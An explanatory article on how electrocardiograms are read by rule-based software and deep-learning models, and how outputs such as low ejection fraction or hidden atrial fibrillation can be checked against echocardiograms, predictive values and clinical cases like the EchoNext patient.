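# Verifying electrocardiogram AI outputs that no human can check on the tracing

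## What an electrocardiogram records and how software reads it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and painless, and clinicians in the United States perform more than 300 million a year, according to *Interpretation of a 12-Lead Electrocardiogram by Medical Students*. Physicians have read the resulting curves, called the tracing, by eye for over a century. Computers have helped them since the late 1950s, and for most of that time the software printed remarks about features of the tracing, such as a tall wave, a missing wave or an irregular rhythm.

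Newer software based on deep learning also reports things that people don't traditionally read from a tracing. Separate models report whether the heart pumps weakly, whether the patient has a rhythm disorder that is absent during the recording, and how old the patient seems to be. A physician cannot tell from the tracing whether such a result is right.

### The tracing

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest. From these the machine derives twelve leads, each a curve of voltage against time from a different angle. The limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) show the heart's electrical activity in a vertical plane. The chest leads (V1 to V6) run from just right of the breastbone round to the left side. Only eight of the twelve leads are recorded separately. GE Healthcare's *Marquette™ 12SL™ ECG Analysis Program* (2019), the physician's guide to a widely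 used program, gives the formulas for calculating the other four (lead III, for instance, is lead II minus lead I).

On standard paper, the tracing runs at 25 millimetres per second, and 10 millimetres of height represent one millivolt. Each small one-millimetre square is therefore 40 milliseconds wide and 0.1 millivolts high.

Each normal heartbeat produces the same series of waves on the tracing. The P wave comes first, a low bump that appears when the atria, the two upper chambers, activate. The QRS complex comes next, a sharp spike that appears when the ventricles activate. These are the lower chambers, which do most of the pumping. The Q wave is the dip before the peak, the R wave is the peak, and the S wave is the dip after it, though not every lead shows all three. The T wave comes last, as the ventricles recover electrically. Physicians also measure the PR interval, which runs from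 the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds, and the QRS complex, which normally lasts 80 to 100. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, should be about level with the baseline, and a raised ST segment can mean a heart attack in progress.

The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS to the end of the T wave, and a long QT interval raises the risk of dangerous heart rhythms. The interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so readers correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, while Fridericia's formula divides it by the cube root. With a QT of 400 milliseconds and 0.64 seconds between beats, the corrected QT is 500 milliseconds by Bazett's formula and 464 by Fridericia's. The choice of formula can therefore decide whether a patient has a "prolonged QT",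 but anyone with the tracing and a calculator can repeat the calculation.

A physician reading an ECG checks the rate, rhythm, intervals, direction of the main electrical forces and shape of each wave, and interprets the findings in light of the patient's history. Some disorders, such as atrial fibrillation, can be seen directly on the tracing. The atria fire chaotically instead of beating, so the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals. In many patients atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and between episodes the tracing shows sinus rhythm, the normal rhythm with a P wave before each QRS.

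### How a rule-based program produces a statement

Conventional ECG software does this kind of reading by following written rules. It first cleans the signal, because breathing and loose electrodes make the baseline drift and mains electricity adds a steady ripple. GE Healthcare's program filters out both, on the grounds that very slow waves and continuous 50 or 60 hertz oscillations cannot come from the heart.

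Next the program finds the QRS complexes, sorts the beats by shape and lines up those of the main type. It builds one representative beat for each lead by taking the median voltage of these beats at each instant. Outliers affect the median less than the average. If five beats have voltages of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 at the same point, their median is 10, while their average is 26. The program then marks where each wave starts and ends on the representative beat, and records heights and durations in a table.

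The program then applies its diagnostic criteria. Welch Allyn's *VERITAS™ with Adult and Pediatric Resting ECG Interpretation* (2019) lists them as "if" conditions, each paired with a statement to "print". If the heart rate is below 120 and the P wave exceeds 0.25 millivolts in any of five named leads, the program prints "Possible right atrial enlargement" and gives the reason as "0.25 mV P wave". If the P wave exceeds 0.3 millivolts, the program omits the word "possible". The rule for atrial fibrillation combines small or undetectable P waves with intervals between beats that do not cluster around any value.

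Programmers take such rules from textbooks and experienced readers, and someone without the manual can infer some of them by feeding the machine known signals and reading its labels. *An ECG–PPG Physiological Signal Emulator* reports a test that fed artificial heartbeats into a commercial electrocardiograph at rates five beats per minute apart. The label changed from "sinus bradycardia" (slow) to normal between 50 and 55 beats per minute, and to "sinus tachycardia" (fast) between 95 and 100, at all three signal strengths tested.

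Both manuals require a physician to review whatever the program prints. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) found edits of some kind in 31.3% of 159,630 reports at one Los Angeles hospital. The physician does not always see the reasoning behind a printed statement, since Welch Allyn lets a hospital turn the printed reasons off. One of the 23 British clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) already considered today's software a black box because it does not show clinicians how it reaches its conclusions. A physician can still look up the program's rules.

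### A statement that a ruler can refute

Left ventricular hypertrophy is a thickening of the muscle of the left ventricle, often after years of high blood pressure. Thicker muscle tends to produce larger voltages. Lead V1 faces away from the left ventricle and records its activation as a deep S wave, while V5 and V6 lie over it and record a tall R wave. The Sokolow-Lyon criterion adds the depth of the S wave to the height of the R wave. Merck Manuals' *Criteria for ECG Diagnosis of Left Ventricular Hypertrophy* gives the threshold as 35 millimetres.

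Suppose a healthy 24-year-old woman has an ECG before a knee operation, and nobody enters her age. Her S wave in V1 is 15 millimetres deep, her R wave in V5 is 24 millimetres tall, her R wave in V6 is smaller, and the rest of the tracing is normal. Welch Allyn's limits depend on age, and the program defaults to 40 when no age is entered.

| Measurement | This patient | Limit at 40 and over | Limit at 20 to 29 |
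|---|---|---|---|
| S wave in V1 | 15 mm | 24 mm | 30 mm |
| R wave in V5 | 24 mm | 26 mm | 30 mm |
| Sum of the two | 39 mm | 35 mm | 45 mm |

The two waves add up to 39 millimetres, 4 more than the limit for a 40-year-old, which the program scores as "Moderate voltage criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy, consider normal variant". A second line warns that the interpretation used a default age. The physician measures the waves and also gets 39, but sees from the date of birth that the limit should have been 45 and strikes the statement out.

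The measurement could have been wrong instead. If the physician had measured 30 millimetres with the ruler on beat after beat, they would have rejected the statement without asking about age. A small difference, such as a sum of 34 on paper against a computed 36, does not refute the program's measurement, because GE Healthcare's program always analyses the signal at full bandwidth, while many hospitals print the tracing through a stronger filter that reduces the peaks of the QRS.

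Makers also disagree about the criterion itself. For a man of 36 with the same 39 millimetres, GE Healthcare's rules produce the statement "Minimal voltage criteria for LVH, may be normal variant". Welch Allyn's rules produce no statement, and a physician can see that this is because their limit for people in their thirties is 40 millimetres.

Measuring the tracing with a ruler cannot establish whether the heart muscle is thick. LITFL's *ECG criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy* points out that the voltage criteria do not measure muscle mass. When the anatomy matters, the patient needs an echocardiogram (an ultrasound examination of the heart) or a magnetic resonance scan. A competent reader can therefore confirm or reject "voltage criteria met" from the ECG alone, but not "left ventricular hypertrophy" as a claim about anatomy. Even the old software printed some statements that the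 curves could not prove, but it tied them to a measurement that the reader could repeat.

### Models trained on labels from elsewhere

An AI-ECG model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on a large set of labeled recordings, without specifying criteria or which wave to measure. For each recording, the training procedure compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the outputs track the labels, including, if training goes well, those of patients the network was not trained on.

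The labels come from outside the tracing. For low ejection fraction, they come from echocardiograms. Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat, so a ventricle that fills with 120 millilitres and pumps out 72 has an ejection fraction of 60%. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) dates the start of the field to 2019, when Attia and colleagues paired ECGs with echocardiograms from over 44,000 patients and trained a network to identify those with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. For hidden atrial fibrillation, developers label tracings in normal rhythm by whether another recording caught the same patient in fibrillation. For ECG age, the label is the patient's age at the recording. Clinics already know that age, so the interest lies in patients whose age the model overestimates or underestimates.

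Because the label comes from a source other than the tracing, it need not correspond to any feature that cardiologists have a name for. The network may rely on a faint change of shape spread over several leads, or on something any cardiologist would notice, such as a wide QRS, and the label alone is not enough to tell which.

Physicians can still check some deep-learning outputs on the tracing. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three paediatric cardiologists provided the labels by looking for listed abnormalities on the tracing and discussing any case in which one of them had found something. Another cardiologist could check that model's results in the same way. GE Healthcare's program has included a neural-network tool for acute coronary syndromes since 2011, alongside written rules that fill more than a hundred pages of its guide. Whether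 a physician can check an output on the tracing depends on the kind of output, whatever software produced it.

### Measures of accuracy

Studies of both kinds of software report sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Attia's model had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. *Left ventricular hypertrophy among adults in a population-based cohort in Haiti* reports a much lower sensitivity for the Sokolow-Lyon criterion, which detected 8.2% of the people whose echocardiograms showed hypertrophy.

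A physician who receives a positive result needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 2% of 10,000 patients had a low ejection fraction, Attia's model would flag 173 of the 200 with the condition and about 1,400 of the 9,800 without it, so only 11% of the positive results would be correct. If 20% of the patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 60% of them correct. Welch Allyn concedes that, for its own hypertrophy rules, even a specificity above 90% would produce more false positives than true positives in the general population.

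Most AI-ECG models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as positive. The area under the curve (AUC) describes performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Attia's model reached an AUC of 0.93.

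A score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the condition occurs. Among patients given a 20% probability, for example, about one in five should have the condition. A high AUC does not establish calibration, because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients. Halving every score leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a model that was well calibrated would then understate every risk by half.

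All of these figures describe groups. A positive predictive value of 11% means that 11 of every 100 patients with a positive result have the condition, but it doesn't show whether a given patient is one of them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias occurs when people make errors because they rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong output, such as when the program prints "inferior infarct" and the physician treats a heart attack that the tracing does not show. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, if the program prints "normal ECG", the physician may miss atrial fibrillation that is plain in every lead.

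In both examples, a careful look at the tracing would have exposed the mistake. But a physician who receives a wrong "low ejection fraction" result can study all twelve leads carefully and still be misled.

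## Whether the answer is really invisible on the tracing

Shaulian and colleagues write that a routine ECG carries information about the heart's structure that a human reader cannot extract. That could mean that cardiologists don't see the condition when they look at the tracing. It could mean that nobody can express the pattern in named measurements, such as the width of the QRS complex. Or it could mean that even the most skilled reader couldn't use the tracing to confirm or reject the output for a particular patient.

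Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as is the case for low ejection fraction. Cardiologists miss most cases when they judge by impression, but ordinary measurements are enough to achieve most of a neural network's performance. Cardiologists can also learn some of the signs, though even with training they cannot determine whether an individual patient's result is right.

### What cardiologists see unaided

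In *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* (2023), Katsushika, Kodera and colleagues asked seven board-certified cardiologists, each with more than eight years of experience, to pick out patients with an ejection fraction below 40%. The cardiologists read 100 tracings, half from patients with the condition, and judged by impression because no established criteria exist for this task.

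They were right 62.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, so the condition wasn't wholly invisible to them. But they recognized only 37.4% of the patients with a low ejection fraction, and correctly ruled it out in 88.3% of the others.

### Low ejection fraction in ordinary measurements

Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024) directly tested the separate question of whether the pattern can be written down, in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*. They took 40,994 ECGs from Stanford, each paired with an echocardiogram made within two weeks, and trained a range of models to detect an ejection fraction below 35%. They tested the models on 11,518 patients held out of training, 9.7% of whom had the condition.

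The neural network worked from the raw curves, had 159,153 adjustable numbers and reached an AUC of 0.94. At a cut-off where sensitivity and specificity were both 86%, its positive predictive value was 40%.

Hughes and colleagues then replaced the curves with 555 measurements that the hospital's Philips software takes automatically, such as the heart rate, the height of the P wave in lead I and the area under the QRS complex in aVL. A random forest, which combines many small decision trees, reached 0.92 on these measurements, and its difference from the network could be due to chance. A plain weighted sum reached 0.90. Software can therefore do nearly as well using only named measurements, though this doesn't prove that the network relies on the same features.

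No physician can take in 555 measurements, so the team cut the list to five that a person can assess by hand. A weighted sum of those five reached 0.86. Among about 2,100 patients who also had a blood test for NT-proBNP, a marker of heart failure, the sum did slightly better than the blood test (0.79 against 0.77). The best single measurement was the height of the T wave in aVR, a lead that clinicians often ignore.

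The team also tested the models on patients from Columbia University's medical center in New York and from the UK Biobank, a research cohort of mostly healthy British volunteers.

| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on the raw curves | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 or 0.74 |
| Random forest, 555 measurements | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Random forest, five measurements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
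| Weighted sum, five measurements | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| T wave in aVR alone | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

(The paper gives two figures for the network in the UK Biobank, one in its text and one in a table.)

Hughes and colleagues conclude that simpler models hold up better at new sites, but their evidence comes almost entirely from the UK Biobank. At Columbia, performance fell by 0.06 for both the network and the weighted sum, and the network still did better. In the UK Biobank, the network did worse than a single T wave, even though they tried eight ways of preparing the signal and reported the best. They suspect a technical difference between ECG machines, which they could not identify. The UK Biobank figures are also less precise, because only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a low ejection fraction.

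### The formula, worked for two patients

The five-measurement model is a logistic regression, meaning that it adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability. With heights in microvolts and durations in milliseconds, the sum is:

z = −9.10
+ 0.00369 × height of the T wave in aVR
+ 0.0203 × duration of the QRS complex in V3
+ 0.0197 × heart rate in beats per minute
− 0.000476 × lowest point of the QRS complex in V3
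+ 0.00673 × corrected QT interval (Bazett)

The probability of a low ejection fraction is then 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The lowest point of the QRS complex is below the baseline, so its value is negative. Its weight is also negative, so a deeper wave raises the sum. The T wave in aVR normally points down, and a shallow or upright one raises the sum too.

In an invented example, Patient A has an unremarkable tracing, while Patient B has a fast heart rate, a wide QRS complex with a deep S wave in V3, a long QT interval and an upright T wave in aVR.

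| Measurement | Patient A | Adds to z | Patient B | Adds to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T wave in aVR | −250 µV | −0.92 | +100 µV | 0.37 |
| QRS duration in V3 | 90 ms | 1.83 | 150 ms | 3.05 |
| Heart rate | 65 | 1.28 | 95 | 1.87 |
| Lowest point of QRS in V3 | −800 µV | 0.38 | −2,000 µV | 0.95 |
| Corrected QT | 410 ms | 2.76 | 490 ms | 3.30 |
| Constant | | −9.10 | | −9.10 |
| Sum (z) | | −3.77 | | 0.44 |
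| Probability | | 2% | | 61% |

A physician can understand this score in a way that they can't understand the network's output. They can see why patient B scores higher, since the T wave and the QRS duration account for well over half of the difference. They can also correct an input. If the software had marked the end of the QRS complex too late, and the true duration was 110 milliseconds, patient B's probability would fall from 61% to 41%.

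It still doesn't verify anything about patient B's heart. If the formula is well calibrated, about 39 of every 100 patients who score 61% have an ejection fraction of 35% or more, and measuring their waves again won't identify them.

The probability also depends on how common the condition is in the patient's population. The formula comes from Stanford patients, and about 11% of their training ECGs were paired with a low ejection fraction. Suppose patient B came from a population where the condition was as rare as in the UK Biobank, 0.28%, and that people with the condition had tracings like those of Stanford patients with it, and people without it had tracings like those of Stanford patients without it. Patient B's probability would then be about 3.5% for the same tracing.

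A physician might instead use the formula to cross-check the neural network. Suppose the network flags patient A, whom the formula puts at 2%. Either the network has picked up something that the five measurements leave out, or it is wrong. The network was more accurate than the formula at Stanford, so the disagreement is worth investigating but doesn't refute the flag.

### Newer models built from readable parts

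Two studies from 2026 went further with readable inputs. Kawakami, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, used ten measurements that standard machines print, plus age and sex. They trained their models at a Japanese university hospital and tested them at a community hospital whose patients were about ten years older. There, the two best models detected an ejection fraction below 40% with an AUC of 0.90, which fell to 0.80 to 0.81 in the group with atrial fibrillation.

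The same team also tried and failed to predict the ejection fraction as a number. In patients without atrial fibrillation at the community hospital, the best models explained 22% of the variation, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. A physician can use measurements of this kind to sort patients by how likely they are to have a low ejection fraction, but not to check whether a reported 38% should have been 46%.

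In *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) at Fuwai Hospital in Beijing built their model from 71 conventional ECG findings, such as "normal ECG" and "incomplete left bundle branch block" (a mild delay in activating the left ventricle). A neural network gives each finding a probability, and a simpler model combines the 71 probabilities. After training on 72,475 ECGs from Columbia, the combined model detected an ejection fraction of 45% or less with an AUC of 0.88 in other Columbia patients and 0.87 in 16,017 patients from another hospital. It outperformed Columbia's network, which was released with the data and works directly from the curves. Some single findings reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.81 in the Columbia patients without further training.

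The Fuwai model is harder to interpret than its list of findings suggests. A cardiologist can judge whether a tracing shows incomplete left bundle branch block, but can't tell from the tracing whether the first network gave that finding a probability of 1% or 4%. The model uses these small differences, so two tracings that any cardiologist would call normal can get different scores for reasons hidden in the first network. Kawakami's inputs don't have this problem, because anyone can measure them again.

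### Teaching readers the pattern

If the pattern consists largely of ordinary features, cardiologists should be able to learn it. Katsushika and colleagues tried this with the seven who had done poorly. They had trained a random forest on 178 measurements (AUC 0.94, about the same as their earlier deep-learning model) and calculated how much each measurement contributed to each prediction. Six findings stood out in the patients whom the model flagged:

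- inverted T waves in leads I, V5 and V6
- low voltage in leads I, II and V4 to V6
- Q waves in V3 to V6
- slow activation of the ventricle in I, V5 and V6
- a long S wave in V2 and V3
- a long corrected QT interval

The cardiologists watched a video explaining the findings and then read the same 100 tracings in a new order. Their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.9%. Sensitivity rose from 37.4% to 71.1%, while specificity fell from 88.3% to 76.6%.

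So part of what the readers had missed was visible once they knew where to look. But no comparison group reread the tracings without the video, so some of the gain may come from practice. The readers also became much more willing to call a tracing positive, and did so for 47% of the tracings, up from 25%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had a low ejection fraction, the readers would have flagged 143 people before the video and been right about 37 of them. Afterwards they would have flagged 282 and been right about 71. They would have found almost twice as many patients with a low ejection fraction, but only about a quarter of their positive readings would have been correct in both cases.

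These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a trained reader could add to a network's positive result. Of 100 patients whom the Stanford network flagged, about 40 had a low ejection fraction. If the trained cardiologists' errors were unrelated to the network's, they would agree with the flag in about 28 of those 40 patients and in 14 of the other 60. Agreement would raise the probability of a low ejection fraction from 40% to about 67%, and disagreement would lower it to about 20%. That would help decide who gets an echocardiogram first, but a 20% chance is still too high to dismiss the flag. The real shift is probably smaller, because the reader and the network work from the same curves, and a wide QRS complex in a patient whose heart pumps normally could mislead both. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a tracing that most influenced an output, don't solve this, since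 a network can respond to the right part of the tracing and still be wrong.

Teaching by example has worked less well. *Prediction of Mortality From 12-lead Electrocardiogram Voltage Data* (Raghunath and Ulloa, 2020) describes a network that predicts death within a year. Its AUC was 0.88 in a test group of 168,914 patients and 0.85 among the 45,285 whose ECGs a physician had interpreted as normal. In a blinded survey, three cardiologists generally could not see the patterns behind these predictions, even after studying 240 labeled pairs of tracings from patients who had died and patients who had survived.

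The two experiments differ in more than the result. The Tokyo cardiologists learned six named findings, while those in the mortality survey had to find the pattern themselves. The survey also used tracings that a physician had already judged normal, which excludes most of the abnormalities a reader could point to, and people die within a year for many reasons besides heart disease. Still, the survey is the best evidence here that a network can use something experts don't see. A physician therefore can't reject an output just because the tracing looks normal.

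### Hidden atrial fibrillation is a harder case

Hughes and colleagues doubt that their result carries over to hidden atrial fibrillation, and earlier work gives them reason to. Sanz-García, Cecconi and colleagues studied 16,316 patients in Madrid who were in normal rhythm, 505 of whom had atrial fibrillation on a later ECG (*Electrocardiographic biomarkers to predict atrial fibrillation in sinus rhythm electrocardiograms*, 2021). They started from 566 variables per recording, including detailed measurements of the P wave, where one would expect an atrial disorder to show.

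Their model reached an AUC of 0.776, but age alone reached 0.764, so the measurements added little. The patients who developed atrial fibrillation had a median age of 82, against 66 for the rest. When the team matched the groups for age, sex and time between recordings, the AUC dropped to 0.653.

Deep learning's published results were much better. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*, Attia's team at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on 649,931 normal-rhythm ECGs and reached 0.87 from one recording, or about 0.90 from several of the same patient.

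However, the gap between 0.87 and 0.776 is not a reliable measure of the network's advantage. The Madrid team had fewer than 400 patients with later atrial fibrillation to train on and was predicting up to two years ahead, whereas the Mayo team counted patients with fibrillation recorded before the ECG or within 31 days of it. Sanz-García and colleagues also object that the network study disregarded the difference in age between the groups. Networks can estimate age from a tracing, so some of the 0.87 may reflect age rather than signs of the arrhythmia. A fair comparison would use the same patients for both kinds of model, as Hughes and colleagues did for ejection fraction.

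Hidden atrial fibrillation is therefore the better candidate for a pattern that familiar measurements don't capture, but these studies don't prove it. A physician with a single result will also find it harder to check than a result for low ejection fraction. A normal rhythm on the tracing isn't evidence against the output, because the model is meant for tracings in normal rhythm.

### A failing heart that the emergency room missed

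In February 2025, a 45-year-old caregiver and security guard came to an emergency room in Queens, New York, after four days of coughing and worsening breathlessness. His heart was beating fast and his chest X-ray was clear. His ECG was abnormal and suggested possible coronary disease, but gave no clear diagnosis. He had recently been exposed to wildfire smoke, and the doctors sent him home with asthma medicine. Kolata (2026) reported the case in the New York Times article *Doctors thought it was asthma. A.I. flagged a serious heart problem*.

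The hospital was running a trial in which EchoNext, a neural network that looks for structural heart disease, analyzed emergency patients' ECGs. EchoNext flagged him as high risk. An echocardiogram a week later showed an ejection fraction of 10% and a leaking mitral valve. Doctors found a rare genetic variant linked to sudden cardiac death, and he received a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis.

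Pierre Elias, who led EchoNext's development, says in NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* that doctors can now diagnose conditions "that the human eye can't". Elias founded the company that markets EchoNext, and the hospital helped fund it. Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, praised the result but told Kolata that the ECG was abnormal and that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for an echocardiogram. She said the abnormality is easy to overlook in a busy emergency room.

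The physician Prasad is much harsher in a blog post about the case, *AI will beat your doctor but a NYTimes story and NatMed paper*. The patient smoked, was short of breath, and had a raised blood marker of heart injury and a "clearly abnormal" ECG. Prasad argues that those facts called for a full cardiac work-up with or without AI.

On Mehran's account, the doctors missed the problem, but it wasn't invisible, because an expert with unlimited time would have found a reason on the tracing to order a scan. She didn't claim, though, that the cardiologist would have read an ejection fraction of 10%, or even a low one, off the tracing. The diagnosis still depended on the scan.

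Elias responds to this kind of criticism that many ECGs are abnormal, and that an echocardiogram for every one of them would "probably bankrupt health care". NewYork-Presbyterian reports that EchoNext flagged about 9% of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. On Elias's view, EchoNext's contribution was to pick this patient out from the many people with abnormal tracings. That is a more modest achievement than detecting something no human can see on the tracing, though it may matter just as much to the patient.

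Mehran and Prasad also knew the man's outcome. A fairer test would mix his tracing with abnormal ones from people whose hearts pump well, and ask cardiologists who don't know the outcomes which patients to scan. A physician who checked this man's tracing after receiving the EchoNext flag would have found an abnormality and might have taken it as confirmation. But the physician could just as easily find an abnormality in a patient whom the model had flagged by mistake.

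## What could show that an output is wrong

In the Queens case, studying the tracing for longer could not have shown how well the man's heart pumped, but an echocardiogram showed it a week later. An output that nobody can check on the tracing may still be easy to check with a reference test, an independent examination whose result is taken as the truth. The test's usefulness depends on how soon the result is available, what the test costs and how much a negative result proves.

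Low ejection fraction has a fast and fairly decisive reference test. For hidden atrial fibrillation, monitoring the heart rhythm can confirm a positive output but cannot easily refute one. ECG age has no reference test if physicians read it as a measure of biological age.

### An echocardiogram for low ejection fraction

*Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original Mayo Clinic network had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7% when tested against echocardiograms in 52,870 patients. The company Anumana has since turned the network into a product and raised the ejection-fraction cutoff from 35% to 40%, in line with treatment guidelines.

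Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested that product on patients from four American health systems outside the Mayo Clinic. Each patient had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other, with a median gap of one day. Among the 13,960 patients whose recordings the software could analyze, 7.9% had a low ejection fraction. The product flagged 84.5% of those patients and gave a negative output for 83.6% of the rest. Of the positive outputs, 30.5% were correct, and 1.6% of the patients with a negative output had a low ejection fraction.

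Anumana paid for the study but took no part in the data analysis, and the Mayo Clinic may profit from the product. But other groups' results are similar. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five external validations, including Carter's, and reported a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%.

The software rejected another 2,040 recordings, mostly because of a filter setting on the ECG machine. If those count as wrong answers, sensitivity drops to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. A physician knows when the software has rejected a recording but gets no warning when an output is wrong. US regulation also limits the product to a positive or negative result, so the physician can't see whether a patient only just crossed the cut-off.

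Many of the errors lie close to the 40% limit. The product flagged 92% of patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less, and the published counts imply that it flagged about 77% of those between 30% and 40%. It also flagged about half of those between 40% and 50%, who count as false positives although their hearts pump less well than normal. It flagged 13.7% of patients at 50% or above, but that group is so large that it accounts for more than three-quarters of the false positives.

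The Mayo network's errors followed a similar pattern. The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that 59% of its false positives had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, although the predictive values it gives imply a share closer to 44%.

An echocardiogram has its own margin of error. Carter and colleagues accepted only ejection fractions measured by Simpson's biplane method. In this method, someone outlines the inside of the left ventricle in two views, once when it is full and once when it has emptied, and software calculates the volumes. Suppose the full volume is 120 millilitres. A positive output would count as wrong if the emptied volume were measured as 71 millilitres, which gives an ejection fraction of 41%, but as right if it were measured as 73, which gives 39%. Carter and colleagues took the values from routine reports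 without having them remeasured. A reading of 60% is much stronger evidence against a positive output than a reading of 41%.

The echocardiogram also has to follow soon after the ECG. Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, criticize a study for accepting echocardiograms made up to a year later. After many months, a low ejection fraction may result from a new heart attack, and a normal one from treatment. The model's AUC stayed at 0.79 whether the study allowed 30 days or 365, but this is weak reassurance because about three-quarters of the patients had their scan within 15 days. The longer windows included all of these patients, so the few late scans could hardly change the AUC.

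### Right and wrong outputs among 10,000 patients

The table shows the results expected from each version's accuracy in 10,000 patients if 2% have a low ejection fraction, as in a screening program, and if 10% do, as might occur among patients with cardiac symptoms.

| | 2019 network, 2% | 2019 network, 10% | 2026 product, 2% | 2026 product, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
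| Correct positive outputs | 173 | 863 | 169 | 845 |
| Wrong positive outputs | 1,401 | 1,287 | 1,607 | 1,476 |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Missed cases | 27 | 137 | 31 | 155 |
| Missed cases per 1,000 negative outputs | 3 | 17 | 4 | 20 |

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across populations. That is doubtful, since every patient in both studies had an echocardiogram, usually because a physician had a reason to order one. The two versions also use different limits, so the table doesn't show that either is better.

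Even so, it gives a sense of how many scans verification would take. With the 2019 network, checking every positive output at 2% prevalence would take 1,574 echocardiograms and find 173 patients with a low ejection fraction, or about nine scans for each patient found. At 10% prevalence, it would take two or three. Checking every negative output at 2% prevalence would take more than 8,400 scans to find the 27 patients the network missed, or about 300 for each.

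A hospital will therefore usually scan only the patients with positive outputs. Its physicians will learn about many of the commission errors that the software could have caused, but few of the omission errors. A missed patient may return a year later with swollen legs and a weak heart, and by then nobody can tell whether the output was wrong or the disease developed afterward. A physician who judges the software by the errors that are found will think it raises too many alarms and misses almost nothing.

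### Later disease after a normal echocardiogram

Some patients with a positive output and a normal echocardiogram later develop a low ejection fraction. Among patients whose ejection fraction was not low at the start, Attia and colleagues found that those with a positive output developed a low ejection fraction at about four times the rate of those with a negative output (hazard ratio 4.1).

König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, got almost the same ratio, 4.04, with a different network at the Leipzig Heart Center. The patients had an initial ejection fraction of at least 50% and another echocardiogram at least three months later, typically after about a year. In 4.2% of them, the ejection fraction had dropped below 40%.

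Out of 1,000 such patients, about 42 would develop a low ejection fraction. At the cut-off the Leipzig team chose for this forecast, the network would give a high score to about 24 of those 42 and about 249 of the other 958. The fourfold risk therefore means that 9% of the patients with a high score would develop the condition, compared with 2.4% of the rest. The other 91% of high scores would still look wrong a year later.

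The result also depends on which patients had a later echocardiogram. Only 14.6% of the Leipzig patients did, and their physicians probably had reasons to repeat it. The forecast also used a lower cut-off (3.3%) than the one for detecting a low ejection fraction on the day of the ECG (4.7%). Some patients in the high-risk group would therefore have had a negative output in ordinary use, so the ratio doesn't apply strictly to false positives.

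One possible reason for the higher risk is that the first echocardiogram was wrong or borderline. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* followed patients with left bundle branch block, a delay in activating the left ventricle, whose first scan did not show a low ejection fraction. Of those with a positive output, 38% later had one, compared with 8.5% of those with a negative output. The median follow-up was only 117 days, so a closer measurement might have found some of this disease on the first scan.

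Another possibility is that disease changes the heart's electrical activity before it weakens its pumping. Shaulian and colleagues favor this explanation and suggest that the networks may detect disease while the ejection fraction is still normal. If so, calling these early positive outputs false is misleading.

The network may also be detecting poor health in general. Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes*, used a stethoscope with a built-in ECG to test 1,007 patients in London who were having an echocardiogram. Of the software's 339 positive outputs, 255 were wrong. Among patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, 27.2% of those with a positive output died or had a serious cardiovascular event within two years, compared with 11.9% of those with a negative output.

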